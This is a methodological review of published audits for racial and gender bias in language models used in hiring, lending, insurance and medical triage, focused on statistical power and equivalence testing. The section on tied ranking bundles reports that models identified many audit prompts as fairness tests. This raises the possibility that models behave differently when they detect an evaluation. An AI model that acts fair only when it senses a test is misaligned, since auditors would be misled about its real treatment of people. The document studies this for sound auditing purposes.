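Placebos also guard against false alarms. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), AI judges compared two answers from the same model, with irrelevant labels attached. The labels alone shifted the verdicts of four of the five judges towards one side. An auditor using only racial labels could have mistaken such a shift for racial bias.

### A worked case

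Vohra and Ravikiran used several of these checks in their September 2026 audit to see whether a pattern Lukk had found in charity requests would appear in hiring, lending and medical triage. In his study, models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but put some groups lower when ranking requests side by side.

The study sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 30,000 requests belonged to the main audit and the rest to additional checks. Each domain had 12 cases, combined with 40 full names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes. At temperature 0, the models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked bundles of four applications, with ties allowed.

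For each domain and format, the audit compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. None of these 36 contrasts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Here are the smallest effects the tests could detect with 80% power.

| Outcome | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (points, scale of 1 to 5) | 0.064 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
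| Ranking, 150 bundles (positions) | 0.251 | 0.132 | 0.232 |
| Ranking, 750 bundles (positions) | 0.074 | Not run | Not run |
| Yes-or-no decision (percentage points) | 0.47 | Not given | Not given |

The equivalence margins were two effects published by Lukk, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. In hiring, Black-named applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The achieved bound of 0.084 is just inside the 0.090 margin, which rules out an advantage as large as Lukk's, but a small advantage still fits the data better than none.

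The original hiring rankings could not exclude a penalty of 0.067 positions, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 bundles to the first 150. The combined estimate was an advantage of 0.008 positions for Black-named applicants, with a 90% interval from a penalty of about 0.036 to an advantage of 0.052 (the achieved bound). The test therefore rules out a penalty of the published size for this group.

The auditors ordered the extra bundles after seeing the first estimate, but this doesn't explain the result, because the new bundles alone pass the equivalence test, with a bound of about 0.055. The switch from a mixed model to standard errors clustered by bundle is a greater concern, because the mixed model's interval was too wide to pass. Another concern is that all 750 bundles reuse the same 12 applications.

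The conclusion is also broader than the test supports. Vohra and Ravikiran write that the test bounds "any hiring Rank penalty", but it covers only Black-named applicants. The margin came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, and he found no ranking penalty for Black claimants.

The ranking tests in lending and triage could not have passed, whatever the estimates. Their standard errors were 0.047 and 0.083 positions, so a 90% interval would extend at least 0.077 positions on either side of the estimate, too far to fit inside a margin of 0.067. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that these tests neither detect nor rule out a penalty of the published size. Matching the precision of the extended hiring test would have taken roughly 450 bundles in lending and 1,400 in triage.

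### What the controls recovered

They also planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the planted sizes, which suggests that the analysis works. But the intervals for the two smallest sizes include zero, and the disputed penalty of 0.067 lies between those two sizes. The interval for 0.25 is also less than half as wide as the others, which is odd if the same analysis produced all four. If it were about as wide as the others, it would run from about 0.05 to 0.33 and still exclude zero.

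These controls appear to test the statistics rather than the models, because Vohra and Ravikiran say they planted the disparities in the rankings. They acknowledge not measuring how well the models recognised what the names signalled. Morla and colleagues found that four models and ten people could identify the intended race of all their 30 audit names, but Vohra and Ravikiran used different names.

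Rerunning Lukk's charity requests through the same process was a more realistic control because he had already reported effects in them. The estimated ranking penalty for Asian claimants was 0.064 positions, compared with his 0.067, and the estimated rating advantage for Black claimants was 0.193 points, compared with his 0.090. But both intervals include zero, and if neither effect existed, both estimates would have the same signs as his about a quarter of the time. The rerun therefore doesn't show that the audit can detect effects of this size.

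The yes-or-no hiring decisions show how a mid-range overall rate can hide ceiling effects. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. Each group received 600 decisions (12 applications × 10 names × 5 models). If only one decision differed between the groups, the gap and its standard error would both be 1/600, or 0.17 points, which matches the published figures.

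The models therefore seem to have always accepted some applications and always rejected nearly all the others, whatever the name. Hardly any were close enough to the cutoff for a name to matter. The narrow interval describes how the models treated these 12 applications at temperature 0, but it is weak evidence about how they would treat borderline applicants.

When the models returned the same decision through a function call, the format software uses to pass instructions to other programs, the interval ran from −1.2 to 4.2 points. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that this format "changes nothing", but the interval includes a gap in favour of Black-named applicants as large as the gap in favour of white-named applicants that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers.

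The researchers turned reasoning off wherever they could. In two models tested with reasoning on, the hiring rating advantage for Black-named applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, but the intervals overlap widely, so the data don't show that reasoning reduces it. The researchers also note that two services introduced sampling that couldn't be controlled, and that the equivalence bounds don't include variation between runs.

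### Why identical applications tied

The ranking bundles came in four versions. Vohra and Ravikiran recorded how often all the candidates tied. In a separate session, they asked the models what each request was for. One form of the question was multiple choice, with "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an option, and another was open-ended.

| What differed within the bundle | Ties | Called a fairness test when offered the option | Called one unprompted |
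|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and the application | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Names from one group, and the application | 0% | 74% | 5% |

Lukk suggested that models split money equally between near-identical claimants because they recognised a test of bias. The hobby bundle results also fit a simpler explanation, that models treat equivalent applications equally when the instructions allow it. But the models described those bundles as fairness tests too, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations. Adding a note about testing to the disguised bundles would help separate them, because the models would then know about the test while comparing different applications.

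The placebo bundles in the last row exposed a fault in the multiple-choice question. They contained no racial comparison, yet the models called 74% of them fairness tests. Without the placebos, the 70% rate for disguised racial bundles would have suggested that the disguise had failed. The unprompted answers suggest that it mostly worked, although they were classified by a keyword rule that nobody had independently validated.

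Ties in the undisguised bundles give no estimate of how the models would rank applicants who differ in other ways. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based all their ranking results on the disguised bundles.

### How a schedule created a disparity

The apparent penalty of 0.32 standard deviations against Black-named applicants came from a side experiment on wording that did not test every application under every name. The schedule assigned 40 name pairs to 12 applications, and because both numbers are divisible by 4, each application got only every fourth pair on the list. Some applications therefore got more Black names than others, and the applications with more Black names happened to be weaker.

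The raw gap was nearly the same under both new wordings, at −0.42 and −0.43 rating points. But the fitted gap was −0.32 standard deviations for one and 0.01 for the other, probably because only one of the analyses adjusted for differences between applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave every application the same number of names from each group, the effects of rewording were 0.01 and −0.01, and neither interval extended more than 0.07 from zero.

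An auditor can catch this mistake before sending any requests by counting how often each case appears with each group. If the counts are unequal, she can compare the cases' average scores from a run that paired every case with every name. Here those averages differed by 0.43 points, which accounts for the whole raw gap. She should repeat the count for every subset she analyses, including what remains after she drops unusable answers.

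### Whether the audit decides the verdict

Vohra and Ravikiran's title claims that the audit decides the verdict and that its effects rival demographic bias. Their main evidence for the second claim is that candidates listed first gained 0.11 rank positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest of the 12 demographic differences in rankings. The interval for the difference between those two numbers runs from −0.167 to 0.057, so the data don't show which effect is larger. The largest of 12 noisy estimates also tends to overstate the true effect, even if every true difference is zero.

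A position effect of 0.11 could easily mislead an auditor who always listed White names first, because it is bigger than the disputed penalty of 0.067. It couldn't mislead Vohra and Ravikiran, because they put each group in each position equally often. Their choice of format didn't change their verdict either, since no contrast was significant after correction in any of the three formats. The false gap of −0.32 shows that a faulty schedule can produce a wrong verdict, which is a narrower claim than the one in the title.

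Chen and Xiao provide a clearer example of the format changing an audit's result. When they forced models to choose between two résumés, the selection-rate ratio against Anglo applicants was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the time. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious because the models strongly favoured whichever résumé came first and responded to differences in content unrelated to ethnicity. But the forced-choice test is the relevant one for an employer who makes a model pick one of two candidates, provided the auditor balances the order of the résumés and checks whether two résumés from the same group produce a similar gap.

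## Judging published audits of hiring, lending and other decisions

A reader can check a published audit with the same calculations an auditor uses to plan one. She needs the number of independent cases, names and wordings, the sampling temperature, the number of draws, and the estimate with its interval. She can then work out how large a disparity had to be for the audit to detect it, and whether the audit's conclusion is consistent with that limit. Auditors often leave out the interval for a null result, but she can usually approximate it from a p-value or a count of discordant pairs.

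### Audits from 2023 and 2024

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023) introduced DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios written by a language model and checked by people. Tamkin and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0, which favoured women and ethnic minorities. An audit with 70 scenarios has 80% power to detect an average shift about a third as large as the standard deviation of the shifts across scenarios. Yang and colleagues reran the scenarios on two Llama models but didn't test which groups the models favoured.

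In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel, Tambe and colleagues found slightly higher ratings for women and minorities in 11 models. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pattern held when the team reworded the evaluation prompt or removed the interview transcripts accompanying the résumés. Those checks make it less likely that one wording produced the result.

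Salinas and colleagues found the opposite when they asked language models for advice involving a named person, such as how much to offer for the person's bicycle or what salary to offer them. Their main model, a GPT-4 version from late 2023, usually gave worse outcomes to people with Black-associated or female names, and names associated with Black women fared worst. The 42 templates cover 14 tasks, each at three levels of detail. If half of the 40 names are associated with each race, each template produced 2,000 answers per race, enough to detect a gap of about 0.09 standard deviations between those particular sets of names.

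The results are harder to generalise to other names, because every Black-associated first name was paired with the surname Washington and every White-associated one with Becker. Anything peculiar to those two surnames would affect the whole comparison. The audit's most useful null result is that the suggested offers became almost identical for all groups when the prompt included a relevant number, such as a car's list price.

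More recent audits have tested newer models, often with more cases, but their results still differ on which groups gain.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues ran the most precise of the recent hiring audits. They wrote four pairs of applications for each of 6,006 job postings, and each model answered "yes" or "no" once per application at temperature 0. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference.

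The published counts of discordant pairs show how large a difference each audit with a null result could have missed. In the next table, negative estimates mean that the model favoured Black or female names, and † marks figures calculated from the published counts.

| Model and comparison | Estimate (points) | Discordant pairs | Detectable gap† | Achieved bound† |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, race | −0.35 | 2,282 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
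| Llama-3.3-70B, race | −0.16 | 895 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| GPT-oss-120b, race | −0.16 | 2,803 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, race | −0.14 | 1,775 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, gender | −0.03 | 3,759 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, gender | +0.11 | 3,422 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

All six results would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point, and five would pass at 0.6. Reusing each posting four times barely reduced precision, since the intervals that allow for it are only slightly wider than those that treat every pair as independent.

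The intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of names. Suppose the lists had 40 names per race, and callback rates for names of the same race had a standard deviation of 1 point. The choice of names would then add a standard error of 0.22 points, and the achieved bound for race in GPT-5.4-mini would rise from 0.43 to about 0.6. That is still far below the 1.6-point gap that Gao and colleagues use as their human benchmark.

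These are good null results, but only for one prompt. The results for GPT-oss-120b need more caution because it called back 13% of applicants in the race comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, although Gao and colleagues describe the same prompt and the same kind of profiles for both. For nine of the other twelve models tested in both comparisons, the two rates are within 3 points of each other. Gao and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so it isn't clear which version of the model's behaviour the null result describes.

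When the same model called back a White-named applicant, it also rejected the otherwise identical Black-named applicant more than 40% of the time. It rejected the White-named counterparts of the Black-named applicants it called back at a similar rate. Gao and colleagues didn't rerun identical prompts, so they can't tell how much of this comes from the model's answers varying between runs.

A small gap in percentage points can also be a large relative gap when callback rates are low. Claude 3 Haiku called back about 25% of applicants, and its callback rate was 5.80 points higher for women than for men. That implies rates of roughly 28% for women and 22% for men, a ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

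The broader claim that bias reversed between generations of models is less well supported than the individual estimates. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only older model in the audit, so the effect of its age can't be separated from its other peculiarities. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0, which also dates from 2023, favoured minorities. Gao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models have since moved towards neutrality, but the newest model in their panel, GLM-5.1, favours Black names by 1.60 points, the second-largest gap in that direction.

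### Twelve profiles, or twenty-four

AgentFairBench, the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, has far fewer cases. It began as a pilot with one model, and the researchers have withdrawn the disparity they first reported. The revised version contains 7,909 decisions by four models, but they come from only 24 hiring, 12 lending and 12 triage profiles. Each model saw each profile under six names, with two or three draws per name. The researchers also varied the instructions, for example by asking the model to reason first or to imagine a panel discussion.

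Four of 34 tests for score differences between groups remained significant after correction, all of them in hiring. Morla and colleagues used simulation to calculate the power of the other 30 tests, measuring effects against the random variation between identical calls.

| Profiles and draws | Power to detect 0.8 standard deviations | Power to detect 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 profiles, 2 draws (hiring) | 98% | 66% |
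| 12 profiles, 3 draws (lending and triage) | 92% | 48% |

The practical size of these effects depends on how noisy the model is. If the noise is roughly normal, 0.8 standard deviations is about 3.7 points out of 100 when Claude Haiku scores job applicants directly, but only 1.4 points for the steadier Claude Fable. In lending, 0.5 standard deviations of Haiku's noise is about a fifth of a step on the five-step scale of interest rates. That could mean one applicant in five pays a rate one step worse because of a name, and the audit would miss this more than half the time.

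Morla and colleagues describe their null results in lending and triage as evidence against large effects and weak evidence about moderate ones. That is about right, although they base it on the study's power, and a confidence interval for each group's difference would support it better. They also recommend that the next study use 36 profiles with three draws each, and they state which results would change their minds.

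Their evidence that models put White men last is weaker. White male names had the lowest average in both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 added later. The reported p-value of 0.028 is the chance that a group named in advance would come last both times if all six groups were equal (1/6 × 1/6). But if they singled out White men because that group came last in the original profiles, only the added profiles test the idea, and the chance is 1 in 6.

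### Fourteen models and fifteen scenarios

For FairFund-Bench, Lukk wrote 75 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education by combining 15 scenarios with five accounts of how the need arose. Lukk then gave versions of these requests under 40 names to 14 models at temperature 0. The models rated the requests one at a time, ranked them in bundles, or divided $10,000 among the claimants in a bundle.

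Black claimants received ratings 0.09 points higher than White claimants on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14). Asian claimants received ratings 0.05 points higher (0.005 to 0.09) but ranked 0.067 positions lower (0.017 to 0.116). These interval widths imply that the audit had 80% power to detect differences of about 0.06 rating points and 0.07 positions. The ranking difference for Asian claimants is slightly smaller than that threshold.

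Lukk concludes that the format of an audit changes the direction of bias. Only Asian claimants show significant effects in both directions, and the interval for their rating effect almost reaches zero. His regression allows for overall differences between models, but not for racial gaps that vary by model or for differences between names of the same race. With ten names per race and a standard deviation of only 0.05 points between names, the rating interval for Asian claimants would run from about −0.01 to 0.11 and so include zero, though the Black advantage in ratings would still be significant.

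The money task has a built-in control. The typical model divided the money equally every time when claimants in a bundle differed only in race, but only 3% of the time when they differed only in how their need arose. The equal treatment by race therefore wasn't due to models ignoring the requests or always splitting the money equally. Not every model treated claimants this way, as Grok 4.20 divided the money equally in only about a third of the bundles where only race differed.

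### Insurance claims and a "Broadly fair" label

Huang, Shamim and colleagues, in *Beyond the Binary*, gave six models 1,388 car insurance claims, each with a photograph of the accident. They changed the claimant's gender field to male, female, non-binary or not specified, and included or omitted the claimant's name and a description of the accident. The models decided whether each claim was eligible, how severe the damage was and how much to pay. The researchers sampled one response per prompt, at the default temperature.

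Three models (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) had no significant differences after correction, and a summary table labels them "Broadly fair". Huang and colleagues give no estimates or intervals for them, so a reader can't tell whether the models' gaps were close to $0 or $100.

The significant results for other models roughly indicate the audit's precision. GPT-5 paid claimants who hadn't specified a gender $136.11 more than men, with a p-value of 0.0006. That p-value puts the estimate about 3.43 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is about $40. Huang and colleagues made 24 comparisons per outcome for each model. For a model with only one real gap, their correction works much like Bonferroni's, so an audit this precise would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about $155. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives $150 to $300, depending on the comparison.

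If the three "Broadly fair" models varied about as much as GPT-5, the audit would have counted an estimated gap of $120 as no disparity and had only a 29% chance of detecting a true gap of $100. Huang and colleagues use the example of an insurer that handles 165,000 claims a year. If half of those claims came from women and the model paid them $100 less per claim, women would lose about $8 million a year.

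The yes-or-no results on eligibility are more precise. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 91.17% of claims from non-binary claimants and 89.43% of those with no gender specified. The p-value of 0.0015 for this difference implies a standard error of about half a point. Another model with similar variation and an estimate near zero could pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point. If Huang and colleagues had published the intervals, they could have made the stronger claim that a difference was smaller than 1 point wherever that was true.

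The audit used only one name for each gender (James, Mary, Alex or Taylor), which limits what it can show about gender. GPT-4o's preference for claimants with no gender specified was significant only when their name, Taylor, appeared, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the name could be responsible. They accurately limit their null results to "the scope and statistical power of the present design" at one point, but elsewhere treat them as direct evidence that equitable claim processing is achievable. That conclusion would require an equivalence test.

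### No refusals, and the rule of three

Some audits look for an event that never occurs in their data. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on requests for career advice, using 30 prompts and eight descriptions of the user, such as "younger male immigrant professional". It sampled one response per prompt at a temperature of 0.2. Neither model refused anyone, which the paper describes as "uniform access".

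The usual standard error is zero here, as it is when every pair matches. The *rule of three* gives a better answer. If the true refusal rate is p, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the refusal rate p at which the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent trials falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For reasonably large n, this is close to −ln(0.05) / n, or about 3/n.

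With 30 prompts per group, the bound is 3/30, or 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). A model that refused 5% of requests from immigrant women would still have a 21% chance of refusing none of the 30. The auditors would have needed about 300 prompts per group to lower the bound to 1%.

Pooling the eight groups doesn't help show that each group's refusal rate is low. Zero refusals in 240 answers puts the overall rate below about 1.25%, if the answers are independent. But if the model refuses only one group, that group's rate could be eight times as high, or about 10%. Repeating each prompt ten times wouldn't help much either, because at such a low temperature the model would mostly give the same answers.

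The rule gives a tight bound when there are many cases. In Huang and colleagues' audit, Claude 4 Sonnet refused none of the 1,388 claims for any gender when the prompt included both a name and a description. Its refusal rate on claims like these is therefore below about 0.2% for each gender. The rule also applies to discordant pairs. If none of 3,000 independent pairs is discordant, the flip rate and the gap between groups are both below about 0.1%.

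The career-advice audit has the opposite problem in its results on tone. It ran 224 tests, comparing every pair of groups on four measures in two models, and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. About 11 of those tests would be significant by chance even if the groups didn't differ. The clearest result was that GPT-4 hedged more, with words such as "might", when advising young US-born men than older US-born women (p = 0.012).

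The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but all 32 published averages for hedging and politeness are rounded multiples of 1/30, which suggests that they are counts per answer. If so, the finding is a difference between 22 and 12 hedging words per 30 answers. The paper calls its findings exploratory, which fits better than its claim of "systematic" disparities.

### The audits compared

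In this table, † marks figures calculated from published results. The others are the auditors' own.

| Audit | Cases, names and wordings | Temperature and draws | Main result (95% interval) | Detectable with 80% power | Does the conclusion fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | 14 tasks with 3 levels of detail, 40 names, 2 surnames | Default, 100 draws | Worse outcomes for Black and female names in most tasks | 0.09 standard deviations per template† | Yes, for these names |
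| Gao and colleagues | 6,006 postings, published name lists, 1 wording | 0, 1 draw | Race gaps from +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) to −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) points | 0.3 to 0.7 points† | Yes for the nulls, no for the trend over time |
| Morla and colleagues | 12 or 24 profiles, 30 names, 5 instructions | 0 or provider's setting, 2 or 3 draws | Groups 1.4 to 2.7 points apart in 4 of 34 tests | Under 0.8 standard deviations of noise, or 3.7 points for Haiku in hiring† | Mostly |
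| Lukk | 15 scenarios with 5 causes of need, 40 names | 0, 1 draw | Black ratings +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14), Asian ranking −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) | 0.06 rating points, 0.07 positions† | Yes for Black ratings, uncertain for the reversal |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,388 claims, 1 name per gender, 4 versions of the prompt | Default, 1 draw | No estimates for the three "Broadly fair" models | $155, if they vary as much as GPT-5† | No, too strong |
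| *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* | 30 prompts, explicit labels | 0.2, 1 draw | No refusals (0% to 10% per group†) | A 5% refusal rate† | No, too strong |

The last entry in the fifth column is the refusal rate at which the auditors would have had an 80% chance of seeing at least one refusal.

### Why audits disagree about direction

Lukk lists eight earlier audits. Two found that models favoured women or minorities, four found the reverse, and two had mixed results. He attributes the disagreement to format, but all six audits with a clear direction used prompts about one person at a time, and none used rankings, so format can't explain why those six disagree. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that such audits differ in their models, cases, cues and measures all at once.

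Low power explains some disagreements between audits, mainly those where one finds a gap and another doesn't. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither. Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5-turbo show how easily a small audit could miss a gap. To detect a gap of 2.12 points with 80% power when 5.8% of pairs are discordant, an auditor needs about 1,000 matched pairs, or about 2,850 résumés per group if every résumé is different.

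Gao and colleagues say the audit that found neither bias used different résumés for different candidates, which they see as its main weakness. Salinas and colleagues suggest that its yes-or-no outcome was too coarse. Either design choice could have hidden a gap of 2 points.

Some results appear to disagree only because one is statistically significant and the other is not. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black names by a significant 0.37 points, while Claude 3 Haiku's difference of 0.35 points was not significant.

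Other disagreements are far too large to be noise. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, while GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61, although both models come from the same company and received the same prompt, postings and name lists. The 2.73-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 2.3 to 3.1, so the models must differ. Even within one family, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points and the larger Llama-3.3-70B by only 0.16.

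An audit's result can also depend on the task. Lukk's clearest example is a 2024 audit of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B by Nghiem and colleagues. The models preferred candidates with female names when choosing among several, but suggested lower salaries for women when considering candidates one at a time. Both results can be right because choosing a candidate and setting a salary are different decisions, so an employer who uses a model for both would need to test both.

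The amount of detail in the prompt can affect an audit's result as much as the decision being audited. Adding a list price removed most of the gaps that Salinas and colleagues found in offers, but detail doesn't always reduce bias. Morla and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities in simple prompts but stopped working when the prompts included realistic context. An auditor who tests only simple prompts could report a null result that wouldn't hold once the system is in use.

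Audits may also combine groups that a model treats differently. A 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus* by An, Huang, Lin and Tai tested five models on about 361,000 randomly generated résumés. As Huang and colleagues summarise it, the models gave women higher scores but penalised Black men. Comparing racial groups without separating men and women could average out those effects.

Low power is unlikely to explain a pattern in a sample that large. With 361,000 independent résumés divided among four groups, an audit could detect a difference of about 0.01 standard deviations between two of them, or 0.03 if each model scored only a fifth of the résumés. Systematic features of the study, such as its choice of names or how it presented candidates, could still have influenced the direction of the pattern.

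An auditor can find out why two audits disagree by changing one feature at a time. She could give one model both the salary question from Salinas and colleagues and the callback question from Gao and colleagues, using the same names and several hundred jobs. If women received lower salary offers but more callbacks, and both intervals excluded zero, she would know that the difference in task caused the disagreement. If only one interval excluded zero, she would have to test the difference between the two gaps before concluding that.

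## Judging published medical audits

In 2024, two research teams asked GPT-4 and a Google Gemini model to rate patients' pain. One team concluded that race made no difference, while the other found that both models underestimated the pain of Black patients. Neither study was conclusive, because the first had too few cases to detect a moderate gap and the second collected thousands of answers about only a handful of cases.

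### Forty cases and a handful of cases

In *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*, Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024) took 40 cases of abdominal, back, head or muscle pain from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records from Boston. (This is not the Young of Young and Matthews.) They wrote 12 versions of each case, one for each combination of six races and two sexes, and asked both models for a pain rating and a treatment plan. They conclude in the abstract that "Race/ethnicity and sex did not influence LLM recommendations." In a Mass General Brigham press release, *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*, the first authors call the results "reassuring".

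The abstract gives no estimate or interval for race or sex, but gives both for the difference between the models. Gemini's odds of recommending a strong opioid were 2.05 times GPT-4's, with a 95% interval from 1.59 to 2.66. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.13 in log-odds, with 480 answers per model. A comparison of two races within one model has only 80 answers per race, so its standard error would be about 0.32 if the analysis ignored the matching.

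Such a comparison has 80% power to detect an odds ratio of about 2.5. If a model recommended strong opioids for 40% of White patients, the rate for another group would have to reach about 62%. For men and women, with 240 answers each, the detectable difference is 40% versus 53%. Young and Matthews cite a study of human doctors in which 56% of men and 45% of women with abdominal pain received an opioid. The audit had only about a 30% chance of detecting a racial gap of that size.

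Matching would have greatly reduced the smallest detectable gap. With 80 matched pairs, 10% of them discordant, that gap is about 9 points, or somewhat larger because each case supplies two of the pairs.

The second team used language models to repeat an experiment in which 222 medical students and residents each rated the pain of one White and one Black patient. According to *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment*, the researchers gave the models each trainee's age, sex and year of training, then ran the prompts 25 times. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *All Too Human* (2024) reports that the models and the trainees gave similar ratings, and that both rated Black patients' pain lower than White patients'.

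Each model may have had up to 5,550 runs, but the runs reuse the same few patients, so they provide little evidence about other cases. The models may also have imitated the trainees described to them, so a hospital that asked for a rating without describing a trainee might get a different answer.

### Discharge instructions and diagnoses

Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, had four models write discharge instructions for 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV. They sent each encounter four times, changing only the patient's race or ethnicity, and compared the instructions' tone, reading level and vocabulary. One test reached a p-value of 0.047, but no two groups differed significantly after correction. They conclude that the models were "relatively invariant to race/ethnicity in terms of linguistic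 and readability measures", and warn that 100 encounters may be too few to detect subtle differences.

The tests treated the four sets of instructions as unrelated texts. With 100 texts per group, such a test can detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. A paired test could detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations if the two versions of each text had a correlation of 0.5.

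The vocabulary results suggest that the unpaired tests were poorly suited to the data. For the 50 most common words, the test statistic should average 147 if race has no effect and every word is an independent observation. The four models scored between 84 and 93, which would almost never happen under those assumptions. The scores were probably this low because the texts for all four racial groups described the same patients and reused stock phrases. The statistic had to reach about 176 to be significant, so vocabulary could have differed considerably between groups without producing a significant result.

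The choice of outcome limits the conclusion more than the sample size does. Two sets of instructions can have the same tone and reading level even if one leaves out a follow-up appointment. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* nevertheless lists this work among studies with limited or no evidence of racial bias. It also lists *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues, 2023), which found no significant racial difference in diagnostic accuracy. That study used typical clinical cases, and if a model diagnoses nearly all of those correctly whatever the patient's stated race, accuracy has little room to differ.

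### A thousand emergency cases

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a much larger audit in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each once without a sociodemographic label and once with each of 31 labels, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. The differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

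An audit with 1,000 matched cases and 10% discordance can detect a gap of about 2.8 percentage points within a single model. A small audit can miss even a sixfold difference if the recommendation is rare. If a model recommends a mental health assessment for 1% of one group and 6% of another, an auditor with 40 cases would expect only two more recommendations for the second group.

The same first author's group also audited opioid decisions. *LLM-Guided Pain Management* describes testing ten models on 1,000 cases of acute pain, each in 34 versions. According to AI-Rx, a newsletter, the models recommended more or stronger opioids for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, but also rated these groups at high risk of addiction. An audit that recorded only prescriptions or only risk scores would have missed one of these findings.

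These results conflict with the conclusion drawn from the 40 MIMIC-IV cases, but they may be consistent with those data. An audit of 40 cases could easily miss a 5-point gap in opioid recommendations that an audit of 1,000 cases would easily find. The audits also used different models and prompts, so sample size may not fully explain the difference in results.

### Changing a patient's sex in emergency triage

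*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), by Young and Matthews, shows how much more readers can learn when an audit publishes the direction of its flips. They built 9,346 pairs of emergency cases from hospital records. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and first name. Five models, run at temperature 0, assigned an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

They reported flip rates and the ratio of flips that gave the female patient the less urgent level to flips that gave it to the male patient. The last column below converts those ratios into gaps, where a positive gap means the model gave the woman the less urgent level more often.

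| Model | Flips when sex and name change | Flips in the Blind test | Gap in points (95% interval)† |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | +4.4 (3.7 to 5.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | +1.7 (1.0 to 2.4) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | +0.5 (−0.1 to 1.2) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5 (−1.3 to 0.2) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8 (−3.0 to −0.4) |

† Calculated from the published flip rates and ratios.

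The null results for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral are good ones because both models would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1.5 points, although Young and Matthews describe them only as near parity.

The claim that all five models reacted to gender by more than chance is weaker. The paper set the threshold for chance at a flip rate of 5%, but measured the instability floor only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%. The Blind test offers a rough check on the other models. As described, it removed the line with the patient's name, age and sex and made the pronouns neutral, which would make the two versions of each case identical and any flips between them random. In three of the five models, answers to these identical prompts differed about as often as answers to the prompts with different sexes, or more often. The check is rough because removing the age may itself make a model less stable.

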